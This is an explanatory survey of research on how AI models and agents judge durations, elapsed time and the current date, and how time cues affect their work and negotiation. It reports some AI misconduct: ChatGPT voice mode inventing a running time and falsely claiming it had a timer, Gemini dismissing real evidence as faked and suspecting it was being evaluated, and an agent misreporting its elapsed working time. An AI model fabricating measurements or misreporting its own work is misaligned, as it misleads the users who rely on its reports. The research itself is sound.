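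Even a correct human duration would be a poor guide to how much work an agent will do. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on the same 500 software problems and compared the tokens used with annotators' estimates of how long each problem would take a person, grouped into time bands. The rank correlation was only 0.32. About 7% of the problems in the shortest band took more tokens than the average problem in the over-an-hour band, and 11% of the problems in the over-an-hour band took fewer tokens than the shortest band's average. Dividing a human estimate by a constant would therefore leave large errors on individual tasks, even if the constant were right on average.

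### Too many minutes, too few tokens

Research on budgets finds that agents underestimate how much they will need, which seems at first to contradict all this. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, information search, software repair and the management of a simulated warehouse. They let each model complete a run without a limit, then replayed the run up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a lower and an upper bound or declare the task impossible.

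In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The same optimism appeared when Lin and colleagues asked for a single estimate at the start of a task, so it is not just an effect of asking midway.

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* and BAGEN measure different quantities, though the former's author, in a reply under it, describes BAGEN as reaching the opposite conclusion about budgets. In three of BAGEN's settings, the budget is the model's own computation, mainly tokens. The warehouse setting has budgets of money, storage space and time, but the time is simulated, with 12 rounds of decisions covering 24 weeks. None of these budgets measures how long the model runs in real time.

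Bai and colleagues found that all eight models they tested also underestimated their token use when forecasting it before the work began. The agents could inspect the code and run commands before estimating, and had to break the job into stages. The correlation between predicted and actual token use never exceeded 0.39.

A model can underestimate the tokens a job will take and still overestimate the time if its time estimate is based on a writing speed much slower than its own. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and a job takes 60,000 output tokens, or 10 minutes. If the model predicts 30,000 tokens and 30 minutes, its token estimate is half the true figure and its time estimate is triple. Those two predictions are consistent only at about 17 tokens a second, a sixth of the model's real speed.

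The August post supports this explanation a little. It says that models tend to underestimate their own generation speed, but gives no figures. Models may instead never connect the two estimates, and take the minutes from human durations and the token count from somewhere else. Errors in token estimates also don't convert directly into errors in time. Bai and colleagues found the largest underestimates in input tokens, most of which come from the history that an agent's model rereads at every step. Reading a token takes far less time than writing one, so even a large number of uncounted input tokens may add only a little to the running time.

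One could decide between these explanations by asking the same model to estimate its tokens, speed and minutes before the same task, but none of these studies did this. Monperrus proposes asking for estimates in tokens, but the token results suggest this would give the user an estimate that is too low instead of too high.

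## How well do agents keep track of time while they work?

An agent should be able to estimate how long a task takes more accurately after finishing it than before starting. Before starting, it has to predict how the work will go and when it will stop. Afterwards, its context contains the commands it gave and the results that came back. The agent still has no clock of its own, so it has to work out the elapsed time from that text.

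### Traces of time in a transcript

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko went through the logs of their agents' runs and found information about time in every one. Some of it was in timestamps. File listings show when each file last changed, and version histories and build logs are dated too. If an agent created its first file at 21:41 and its latest at 22:19, it can infer that it has been working for at least 38 minutes.

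Many tools also report how long they took, as when a set of software tests ends with "Finished in 2.34s". An agent could add up these durations, but the total would leave out the time the model spent generating text. In the AgentTime project's early runs on ProgramBench, the model spent more than 80% of the running time thinking and writing.

When a tool reports no duration, an agent might estimate it from how long such a tool usually takes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models could learn this from timestamped tool calls in their training data, though their experiments don't test the idea. An agent might also use the length of the transcript, since more steps generally take more time, but it can only convert length into minutes if it knows how fast it writes. The agent's own earlier remarks in the transcript, such as "this should take about ten minutes", are forecasts and give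 it no evidence of how much time has actually passed.

File dates and reported durations come from a computer's clock. Without these, an agent would have to judge time from the length of its transcript and how long things usually take, roughly as a person does without a watch.

### When length and timestamps disagree

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of cue in 2025, using their 300 pairs of replies. Without timestamps, the six models usually judged correctly that the longer reply had taken longer to generate. The researchers also asked the models for their reasons and had another model sort them. Text length was the most common reason, but content was also common, and judgments based on content were less accurate. Telling the models that generation time is proportional to the number of tokens raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points.

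The researchers then added timestamps to both conversations. In one version, the timestamps showed that the longer reply took more time. In another, they showed that it took less time, as could happen if a slower machine had written the shorter reply, so the correct answer was the shorter reply. A third version kept the second version's timestamps and added accurate token counts.

| Model | Timestamps agree with length | Timestamps contradict length | Contradiction plus token counts |
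|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80.9% | 26.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% | 47.7% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 74.0% | 40.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 96.6% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 99.2% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

Guessing would score 50%, and always choosing the longer text would score zero in the last two columns. The two smallest models therefore relied on length in most of the contradictory cases, even though they had the timestamps. The token counts were accurate but irrelevant once the timestamps gave the answer, yet they still lowered the scores of four of the six models to close to 50% or well below it.

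Size alone doesn't explain which models failed, because QwQ-32B has less than half as many parameters as the two models that scored 40.1% and 48.8%. QwQ-32B and the DeepSeek model are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this presumably helps them subtract one timestamp from another. The DeepSeek model is a 70-billion-parameter Llama with extra training in reasoning. It scored 94.3%, while the ordinary Llama of that size scored 40.1%.

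All six models are old, and current agents reason before they answer, so most current agents would probably pass this test. Still, the test shows that a model can have the correct time in its context and judge time by the amount of text instead.

### Recall without timestamps

Wang and colleagues asked models to compare two replies. In his third experiment, Garikaparthi gave each model a task and the response it had just written, with no information about time, and asked how many seconds the response had taken to generate.

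GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. The small open model OLMo3-7B came closest, estimating 30 seconds for tasks that had taken 27. Garikaparthi attributes this to coincidence, citing a correlation of −0.06 between the model's estimates and the real times. But he gives the same figure for the model's forecasts, so it may not apply to its estimates of finished tasks.

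GPT-5 did better here than in its forecasts, which were typically six times too long. This may be because it now had the response to go by. Some of the 19 seconds would still have been invisible to it, because GPT-5 also reasons in text that does not appear in its reply. Garikaparthi also asked the models which task in each of his difficult pairs had taken longer, once they had completed both. They did no better than they had beforehand.

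The fourth experiment used the six longer jobs in which the model had access to tools. GPT-5 completed all six in 41 to 75 seconds each. Its later estimates of how long they took were 0.4 times the real duration for one job and 4.4 to 28 times for the other five. In the largest error, it estimated that 67 seconds of work had taken about half an hour.

GPT-4o, by contrast, underestimated how long it had worked. Four of its six runs lasted a little over ten minutes, but it recalled two of them as about 30 seconds and the other two as even less. This is the paper's most striking result, but it is hard to interpret. All four runs failed and ended between 609 and 616 seconds, which looks more like a time limit or a series of timeouts than four jobs that happened to take equally long. If GPT-4o spent most of the ten minutes waiting, it may have written only half a minute's worth of text. Its answers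 would then be fair estimates of the time it spent writing, though far too low for the total elapsed time.

After GPT-5 had estimated and completed five tasks, Garikaparthi also told it its error on one of them, for example that it had estimated 120 seconds for a task that took 28.8. Its estimates averaged 13.2 times the real duration on those five tasks and 2.3 times on the next five. The two sets contained different tasks, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

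### Recall with the logs in view

Garikaparthi's study tested early agents on short runs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 a similar question and varied what evidence the agents could see.

The researchers took 23 tasks that each agent had already completed without a time limit. Ten were exam questions from GPQA Diamond, ten came from CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results, and three were other command-line tasks. For each finished run, they asked the agent, "How long did it take you to complete this task?" and requested an answer in minutes. They asked in forked copies of the session so that one answer could not influence another.

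One fork had a tool that returned the elapsed time, another had only the agent's usual tools, and a third had no tools and could only reread its context. The researchers also rebuilt the transcript from the logs and sent it to the model outside its harness. In the last condition, they removed timestamps and other explicit mentions of time from this transcript.

With the elapsed-time tool, the answers were almost exact. Removing that tool, then all tools, then the harness changed the errors much less than removing the mentions of time. The table shows the typical factor by which the estimates were off in either direction. The first figures for Astra and Fable are approximations calculated from how much their errors grew.

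| Agent | Time cues present | Time cues removed | Removed, without exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.07 | 5.38 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 1.04 | about 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | about 1.4 | about 2.6 | 2.0 |

For a ten-minute run, an error of 1.07 means an estimate of roughly nine and a half or ten and a half minutes, while an error of 5.38 means an estimate of either 54 minutes or less than two minutes.

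An earlier round of the experiment, published in August, had similar results. Agents with their usual tools were off by only a few percentage points, and errors doubled once the researchers redacted all mentions of time. Unlike in October, the estimates had already become clearly worse when the researchers took the transcript out of the harness.

The exam questions account for most of Sol's and Astra's errors. An agent working on such a question mostly thinks, and the version without time cues also lacked the model's stored reasoning, so the transcript may have contained little more than a question and an answer. Some of the increase in errors could therefore come from the missing reasoning rather than the missing timestamps. On the other tasks, where the transcript still showed the commands and results, the agents' estimates were typically within a factor of two. That is accurate enough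 for a rough estimate, and it probably reflects some knowledge of how long such steps take.

Without the time cues, Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 replies, and the researchers had to ask again for a best guess. Fable gave no number 8 times. Declining to answer was arguably the right response. Sol always gave a number and had the largest errors.

### Counting steps

An agent could keep rough track of time without timestamps if transcript length alone predicted running time well. In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared running time with the number of visible events in the transcript. The correlation was 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex. For the agents' own reports after the run, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.48, so event counts were slightly better for ranking the runs by duration in both harnesses.

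A high correlation doesn't mean the estimates are right. The figures for Codex may be lower simply because GPT models there tended to stop after similar lengths of time, which leaves less variation to detect.

In the August results, the agents' estimates still had a correlation of 0.4 with the real running time after controlling for transcript length. The August interpretation was that agents track more than the number of tokens. The October paper states more cautiously that its correlations do not establish whether the agents' reports contain any information beyond transcript length. Even if they do, that information need not come from a sense of time. These agents had timestamps in their sessions, so they could give different estimates for two runs with equally long transcripts because they read different timestamps.

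### Reading a clock and sensing time

A person who has worked for an hour without looking at a watch usually knows that more than ten minutes have passed. This sense is vague, but it is constant and effortless. The experiments give little reason to think that agents have anything like it. Their estimates are good when the context contains clock readings and much worse when it does not, as one would expect if they were reading the time rather than sensing it.

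An agent can't work out from a clock reading how long it has been working unless it also knows when it started. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1 to work on a GPQA chemistry question for 75 seconds. In Codex, it thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock to keep to the 75 seconds. It then counted from that check and didn't answer until 15 minutes into the run. On the two hardest questions in this part of the study, the first check came 4 to 11 minutes into the run in Codex and 35 seconds to 10 minutes into the run in Claude Code.

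An agent may also never check the clock. Cockayne (2026), in *Why can't agents tell the time?*, describes a coding agent that had set itself a 90-minute limit. About four minutes later, it wrote in a report that it had used "about 50". Cockayne, a software developer, suspects that the agent had estimated a time for each step of its plan and added up the estimates at the end. Fifty minutes would be reasonable for an engineer doing the same work. If he is right, the agent reported a sum of forecasts based on human working times, not a measurement of elapsed time. Comparing the reported total with the estimates in the plan would test this, but Cockayne doesn't do so.

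In another of his sessions, the agent began by writing down "started 08:43 UTC". It finished at about ten past nine and reported the time correctly. This was the only one of the three sessions he describes in which the agent noted the start time. Three sessions are not much evidence, but the difference fits the August results from AgentTime. Agents that reported their time in the same turn as the work often overestimated how long they had worked, while those asked in a later turn were much more accurate. A separate question about time may prompt an agent to look back for dates in its transcript.

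Current agents can usually reconstruct how long they have worked if someone asks, but they don't necessarily do so while they are working, when the figure would affect what they do next. This would reconcile Cockayne's 50 minutes with Sol's error of 7%. An agent that estimates it has used 50 of its 90 minutes has a reason to start wrapping up. Having the correct time may not be enough to prevent an agent from stopping early, though. Cockayne gave the session with the correct times two hours, and it stopped after less than half an hour.

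General ability doesn't guarantee that an agent can judge how much work remains, either. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.35 between how strong an agent was and how well it judged its remaining budget, although most of those budgets were measured in tokens rather than time.

### Waiting

Time spent waiting is harder to reconstruct than time spent working, because a wait may add no text to the transcript.

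Some evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the AI Village, a project in which agents built on leading AI models have used computers to work on shared tasks since April 2025. An analysis of the logs found that the agents reported their working time accurately when timestamps were present. Across 6,070 logged pauses, when an agent chose to stay idle, the typical gap between estimated and real time was more than twice as large.

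An agent can easily measure a wait if it set the length itself, for example by running a command that makes the computer pause for 600 seconds. Some agents in AgentTime did this to fill the time after they appeared to have finished. An agent waiting for a person to answer an email doesn't set the length of the wait, so it needs to check the clock or a timestamp on the reply.

Agents in the AI Village also adopted one another's time estimates. After an agent saw another agent's figure, its next estimate was within 2 minutes of that figure, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases where it had not seen it. In one incident, an agent reported "80+ minutes" of work when 74 minutes had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it.

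An error of six minutes in 74 is small, but larger errors could spread in the same way. In the logs, three agents would seem to have estimated the same duration independently, when two may only have repeated the first one's figure.

### The invented mile

In the best-known failure to keep time, a TikTok creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile. Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue* that Husk told it to stop seconds later. ChatGPT claimed that he had taken more than ten minutes, then insisted that Husk was wrong.

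Laurie Segall, host of the podcast *Mostly Human*, showed the video to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026) reported on 10 April that Altman called the problem "a known issue" and said it would take "maybe another year before something like that works well". He explained that the voice model had no way to start a timer.

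Husk then played Altman's remarks to ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year Before ChatGPT Can Start a Timer*, the model replied that other voice models might lack the ability to time things but that it could do so. Husk asked it to time another mile and said almost at once that he had finished. ChatGPT gave him a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

Both results are believable times for a person running a mile. ChatGPT had no measurement, so it seems to have produced the kind of number that usually follows such a request, much as a model without timestamps gives a human duration for its own work. Its false claim to have a timer made this worse by giving Husk a reason to trust the number. Willison (2026) notes that voice mode at the time still ran on a model from the GPT-4o era, so the video is weak evidence of what the best text models or agents could do that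 spring. An agent with a command line could have saved the start time and subtracted it from the end time.

OpenAI replaced the voice model with GPT-Live on 8 July. According to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the earlier model waited for the user to stop speaking before it responded, while GPT-Live processes sound continuously and decides many times a second whether to speak, listen or call a tool. OpenAI says this helps it "maintain a better sense of time". That is plausible, because the model keeps running through a silence, and its steps could serve as a crude clock. But the announcement includes no test of timekeeping and doesn't mention a timer.

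It is unclear whether the new model can time a run. Husk tried it around its launch, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* describes a spelling test, in which the model found two of the four Es in "seventeen". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list an updated voice model, GPT-Live-1.1, on 15 October, with more natural accents and new voices. No entry from late September through October lists a timer, and OpenAI's help page for the feature, *ChatGPT Voice*, still advises users to check answers to time-sensitive questions. Altman's year runs until spring 2027.

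## How does a model work out what the date is?

A language model with no date in its context has to infer the present date and time, a task called temporal self-location. The latest news it has comes from its training text, so it must allow for the time since that text ended, much as someone returning from six months at a polar station allows for six months of missed news. Unlike that person, the model has no record of how much time has passed.

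### From the last training text to today

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training data end. Even this date is hard for the model to infer, because the data contain relatively little about the last months before it. People keep writing about any given month for years, in reviews, court rulings, histories and passing mentions. A model whose data end in September 2025 has five years of writing about the summer of 2020 but only a few weeks of writing about August 2025. If it estimates its cutoff from where the data become sparse, the estimate will probably be too early.

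The training data of OLMo 2, a family of open models, run to December 2023. For *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases such as "In 2015" in those data. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. The slow accumulation of text about recent years can hardly explain a gap of 13 years or more, so the choice of sources must matter too. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, notes that even a recent crawl of the web can include outdated pages.

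*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimates where a model's knowledge effectively ends by testing the model on successive versions of the same source. When van Adrichem and colleagues compared 13 models, every estimate made this way was too early, by between six months and just over five years.

Models also tend to give too early a date when asked for their training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists the answers of 23 models whose developers had declared a cutoff. Six gave the same month as the developer, and the other 17 gave an earlier date. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, almost three years before its declared cutoff of July 2024. The scarcity of recent text in training data may not be the only reason. September 2021 was also the cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, so gpt-oss may have repeated a date from older models'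 replies on the web.

Pęzik and colleagues also asked the models 1,713 questions about news events. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events in the next 22 months and 0.05 on later ones. They suggest the first drop marks the end of an early training phase. But a dozen models from other companies show a drop in the same month, which points to a shared cause, such as the supply of text or the questions themselves.

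After its data cutoff, a model is trained further and tested before it is put into use. Claude Fable 5's training data end in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company released the model on 9 June 2026 and will not retire it before 9 June 2027. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the next version's cutoff as June 2026, its release date as 1 September and its earliest possible retirement as September 2027. Some models last much longer, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, alongside Fable 5.

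A model could combine these delays into an estimate. The dates here are invented for illustration:

- The model knows a lot about events up to June 2025 and little about later ones.
- Because recent text is thin, it adds three months and puts its cutoff in September 2025.
- It adds five months for further training and testing, which puts its release at the start of February 2026.
- It assumes a year of use, to the end of January 2027. The middle of that year is the start of August 2026.

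The best single guess is then August 2026, 14 months after the model's knowledge becomes sparse. Guessing 2025, the last year in the training text, would be wrong on every day of the model's use, whereas 2026 would be right for 11 of the 12 months.

Taking the middle assumes that people use the model evenly over the year. Many users switch when a newer model comes out, which favours an earlier date, but a company may keep a model running well past the promised minimum, which favours a later one.

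### Which year models assume

The open models that researchers have tested don't seem to add these delays. van Adrichem and colleagues measured the assumed year in two ways. The first relies on verb tense. They gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and looked at the probabilities for the next word, then did the same for other years. "Was" and "were" count as past, and "is", "are" and "will" count as present or future. The assumed year is the first year y for which

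P(past | y) < P(present or future | y).

Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, the assumed year differed from the cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was earlier in eight and was later in one.

The second way was to ask for the year in ten different wordings. After pretraining alone, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first stage of post-training, it answered 2023 to every wording. Its data run to December 2023, so that is its cutoff year, but nobody outside the laboratory could have used the finished model that year.

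The researchers then altered the post-training text. When they added 200 to every year in it, the model gave the current year as 2223. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, it answered 2021. The year the model gives therefore depends heavily on the years in its post-training text, as one would expect from textual mimicry. These experiments used a model with only one billion parameters, and a larger model that reasons before it answers may do better.

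### Evidence of a later date

A line in the system prompt giving the current year can correct the year a model states. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the line "The current year is" with every year from 1900 to 2250. An OLMo 2 model post-trained with such a line gave the right year in 94.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for one without that training.

Even in the model with the special training, the verb tense switched at the right year in only 1.7% of cases. With 2041 in its prompt, that model answered 2041 when asked for the year but still changed from past to present or future tense at 2024. Among larger models, Qwen3.5-27B always gave the year in its prompt when asked, but its tense matched that year in only 53% of cases, and no other model reached 40%. The test covers only a single word after a bare phrase, so it doesn't measure how often such models get the tense wrong in full replies.

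Models can also reject evidence of a later date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released it (Goldman, 2025, *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*). *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account. Gemini denied that it was 2025. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it replied that he had faked them with AI and cited small details in image thumbnails as proof. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini searched the web and accepted the date.

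He thought he might have had an earlier version with an out-of-date system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, it was some evidence against what he told Gemini.

A model can reason its way into such a refusal. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the year is 2025, and someone shows it an article dated 2025 that is 50 times as likely to appear if the year really is 2025. The odds rise only to 1 to 20, so the model still concludes that the article is probably forged. More articles from the same person add little, because someone who forged one could have forged them all. Search results are harder to dismiss because they come from a different source. The mistake is mostly in the starting odds, since a model that allowed for the delay between training and use would have considered 2025 likely from the start.

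A model can be given the right date and still doubt it. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes asking Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the summary of Gemini's reasoning described the newsletter as fiction set in the future. Nothing in its edits showed this. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports similar reasoning with a prompt dated 12 February 2026. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini considered whether it was in a test or a fictional setting, or whether the system clock was wrong. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable. Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini on so many evaluations that it came to expect one everywhere.

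These are individual reports about one model family, but the problem predates Gemini 3. In April 2025, a user reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that the model had attributed dates in 2025 to a fault in his computer's clock. When he questioned this, the model apologized and said that 3 April 2025 was only about a year away.

In its prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from January 2025 would when talking to someone from the current date. This gives the model separate dates for its knowledge and the present, and makes it normal for them to differ.

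Having the current date doesn't give a model information about events since its training, though. Willison explains that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic removed the statement for Claude 4.7, which has a later training cutoff.

### Do models have a reference year?

People would probably judge 2015 and 2005 to be further apart than 1625 and 1615, although both pairs are ten years apart. *The Other Mind* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. Twelve models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and versions of Llama and Qwen, rated the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model rated a million pairs.

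The researchers compared the ratings with three measures of distance. One was the difference between the logarithms of the two years, and another was the number of digits one would have to change to turn one year into the other. The third depends on a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, it is

d(i, j) = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |.

If the years are on opposite sides of R, one adds the logarithms instead. When R is 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is about 28 times the distance between 1615 and 1625. This follows the Weber–Fechner law from psychology, by which a fixed difference seems smaller between larger quantities.

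The reference-year measure gave the best fit for six of the twelve models. No measure fitted the two smallest Llamas. The reference-year measure did best on Qwen2.5-14B, where it explained 63% of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models spontaneously adopt a reference year and judge distances from it as people do.

The evidence for a reference year near the present is weaker than it sounds. The researchers chose 2025 themselves because they thought other properties of the years would distort a fitted value. They also looked for the region where each model distinguished neighbouring years most sharply. This region was fairly clear in five models: 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. Three of these are closer to the most common years in OLMo 2's training text than to 2025. For GPT-4o,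 the measure fitted even better when the prompt called the same figures "numbers" instead of "years", so its pattern may have little to do with time.

Li and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to the training text. They examined three embedding models, which turn text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, and found that the vectors for years in the distant past and future already form dense clusters. Those for future years are especially similar, probably because the text describes few distinct events in them. The researchers argue that a model uses the text to build its own sense of time, rather than only imitating the text's surface. They found units inside the models that respond more to years than to plain numbers, and in several models these units were least active around a particular year. But a model could learn all of this from the uneven coverage of years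 in human writing, without treating any year as the present.

### The date, the hour and the gap

A model may lack the date, the user's local time, and the time since the last message. A date in the system prompt supplies only the first.

If the prompt gives the date as Friday 4 December 2026, it could be morning or night for the user. Even the date may be wrong for them, because when it is 8 p.m. on Friday in Los Angeles, it is already Saturday afternoon in Auckland. Adding a time to the prompt, as Anthropic's template allows, helps little without the user's time zone.

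A single date at the top of the conversation doesn't show how long the user was away between two messages sent on the same day. The model would need a timestamp on each message to work that out.

### "Recently", "tonight" and "tomorrow"

The meaning of some words depends on when they are used. "Recently" in an article from 2015 refers to 2015 or shortly before, but the model learns from that article alongside articles from other years. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 models about the most recent instance of 18 recurring events, such as the Summer Olympics. After pretraining alone, the models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4% of the prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. With the right date in its context, a model could at least work out that another Olympics must have taken place since, even if it couldn't name the winners.

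Interpreting "tonight" also requires the local time. With only the date, a model can assign "tonight" to 4 December, but it can't determine whether the evening is twelve hours away or nearly over. It may then infer the time from the tone of the conversation, which could be why some users receive bedtime messages in the morning.

To interpret "tomorrow", a model needs the date on which someone wrote it. Suppose a user writes on Friday, "My exam is tomorrow," and returns on Saturday morning to ask for last-minute tips. If the system prompt still gives the date as Friday, the model will treat the exam as a day away. If the software has updated the date to Saturday but the first message is undated, the model may take "tomorrow" to mean Sunday. In both cases, it could advise the user to get a good night's sleep before an exam that is actually that day.

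## What changes when a model is given a clock?

If every message in the exam conversation carried a date and time, the model could work out that "tomorrow" had become today. It would still have to change its advice, suggesting a quick review instead of an early night. Measuring time and acting well on the measurement are separate abilities. Agents with a tool that returns the elapsed time can report it almost exactly, but that doesn't show that they will hurry, stop or check something again when they should.

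### Negotiating against a deadline

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate to test whether time information improves decisions. One model played a hiring manager and the other a job candidate. They had to agree on seven issues, including salary, holiday and location, and each had a private table showing how many points every option was worth to it. Their interests were opposed on some issues, but they could also make trades that left both better off. Either side could walk away and take an outside offer worth 4,500 points.

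In the main experiment, two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, negotiated with a time limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate a spoken conversation, the software also deducted time for each message at 150 words a minute, and the instructions explained this rule to both agents. In one condition, the agents were told the limit only at the start. In the second, they also saw the remaining time with every message they received, such as "137 seconds left". Sehgal and colleagues ran 300 negotiations per condition, 100 for each limit. The table shows how many ended in a deal.

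| Limit | Stated once | Remaining time shown every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All | 4% | 32% |

The countdown hardly changed what the agents offered. In both conditions, the last offer was worth about 19,500 points to the two sides together, more than twice what they would get if both took their outside offers. But the odds that an agent accepted an offer were 6.4 times higher with the countdown, after adjusting for the time limit and the offer's value to its recipient.

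The agents were able to make a deal. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages, the same model reached agreement in 98% to 100% of negotiations. Under the time limits, agents without a countdown sent 6.7 messages on average but usually failed to agree. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because a long message takes more time than a short one but counts the same toward a message limit. Sehgal and colleagues therefore treat it as a diagnostic contrast rather than a matched test.

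In principle, the agents could have kept track of the time themselves. Their messages averaged 93 words, which take about 37 seconds at 150 words a minute, so six messages take about 223 seconds. This is the easiest case of converting text to seconds, since the agents had both the text and the rate and lacked only the time the model took to generate each message.

### Why a countdown might help

The countdown may have helped the agents by showing them how much time was left or by reminding them that there was a deadline. A line like "137 seconds left" does both, just when an agent is deciding whether to accept an offer. The agents without a countdown may have lost track of time, or they may have had a good estimate of the remaining time and failed to use it because nothing reminded them of the deadline.

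Another experiment replaced the countdown with the line "Deadline approaching-act with urgency." The line appeared at every turn, even when the deadline was still minutes away, and contained no information about the time left. Agents with this line closed more deals than agents with the countdown, both overall and at the 360-second limit. This suggests that the agents lacked more than a measurement of time, since an exact measurement should otherwise have helped them at least as much as a vague warning.

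In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments with three models. In one, the agents saw the original time limit again at every turn, but not how much time was left. In the other, they had to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each action. The researchers repeated the original two conditions alongside each follow-up because results had shifted since the first experiments.

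| Model | Follow-up | Limit stated once | Follow-up result | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Limit repeated | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Limit repeated | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Limit repeated | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Own estimate | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Own estimate | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Own estimate | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

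Repeating the limit helped two of the models a little, so a reminder alone accounts for only a small part of the countdown's benefit. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when it made its own time estimates than when it was given the countdown. It evidently had enough information to act on the deadline but didn't do so until it was instructed to think about the time. Its estimates may still have been poor, since writing about the deadline before every action could have helped by reminding the model of it. Comparing the estimates with the software's timer would show how accurate they were.

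GPT-5-mini closed slightly fewer deals when it estimated the time. The researchers then removed the deduction for speaking time, which made the limits easy to meet. Agents that didn't estimate the time closed 95% to 98% of deals, while those that did closed 21%, 52% and 60% at the three limits. It is unclear why the same instruction helped one model and harmed another.

The countdown's effect also varied widely across the ten model configurations in the original study. In nine of them, it raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, but the increase was statistically clear in only five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off never closed a deal, with or without the countdown. Sehgal and colleagues suspect that it was a weak negotiator, but its messages may also have been too long. Without the countdown, they averaged 208 words, or 83 seconds of speaking time, so fewer than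 three fit into the shortest limit. With the exact time left shown at every turn, the average fell only to 200 words, and each message still used between a fifth and a third of the limit.

Reasoning also takes time. With reasoning turned on, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message and sent only about two messages before time ran out. Without a countdown, its deal rate was 0%, compared with 31% when reasoning was off.

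The countdown's benefit depends heavily on the time limit. With a 30-second limit and no deduction for speaking, the countdown raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 1% to 84%. At 120 seconds or more, the agents almost always reached a deal with or without it. In a second, harder negotiation, the countdown never raised the deal rate above 5%. Sehgal and colleagues didn't test people, who might also do badly if they were told the time limit only once and had no watch.

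### When is an answer out of date?

An assistant that has looked something up has to judge how long the answer stays current. It may give a user yesterday's share price if it relies on an old answer for too long, but looking everything up again wastes time on facts that haven't changed. Cheng and colleagues built the TicToc dataset to test this judgment. It contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. Each conversation ends with a question that the assistant could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling a tool again.

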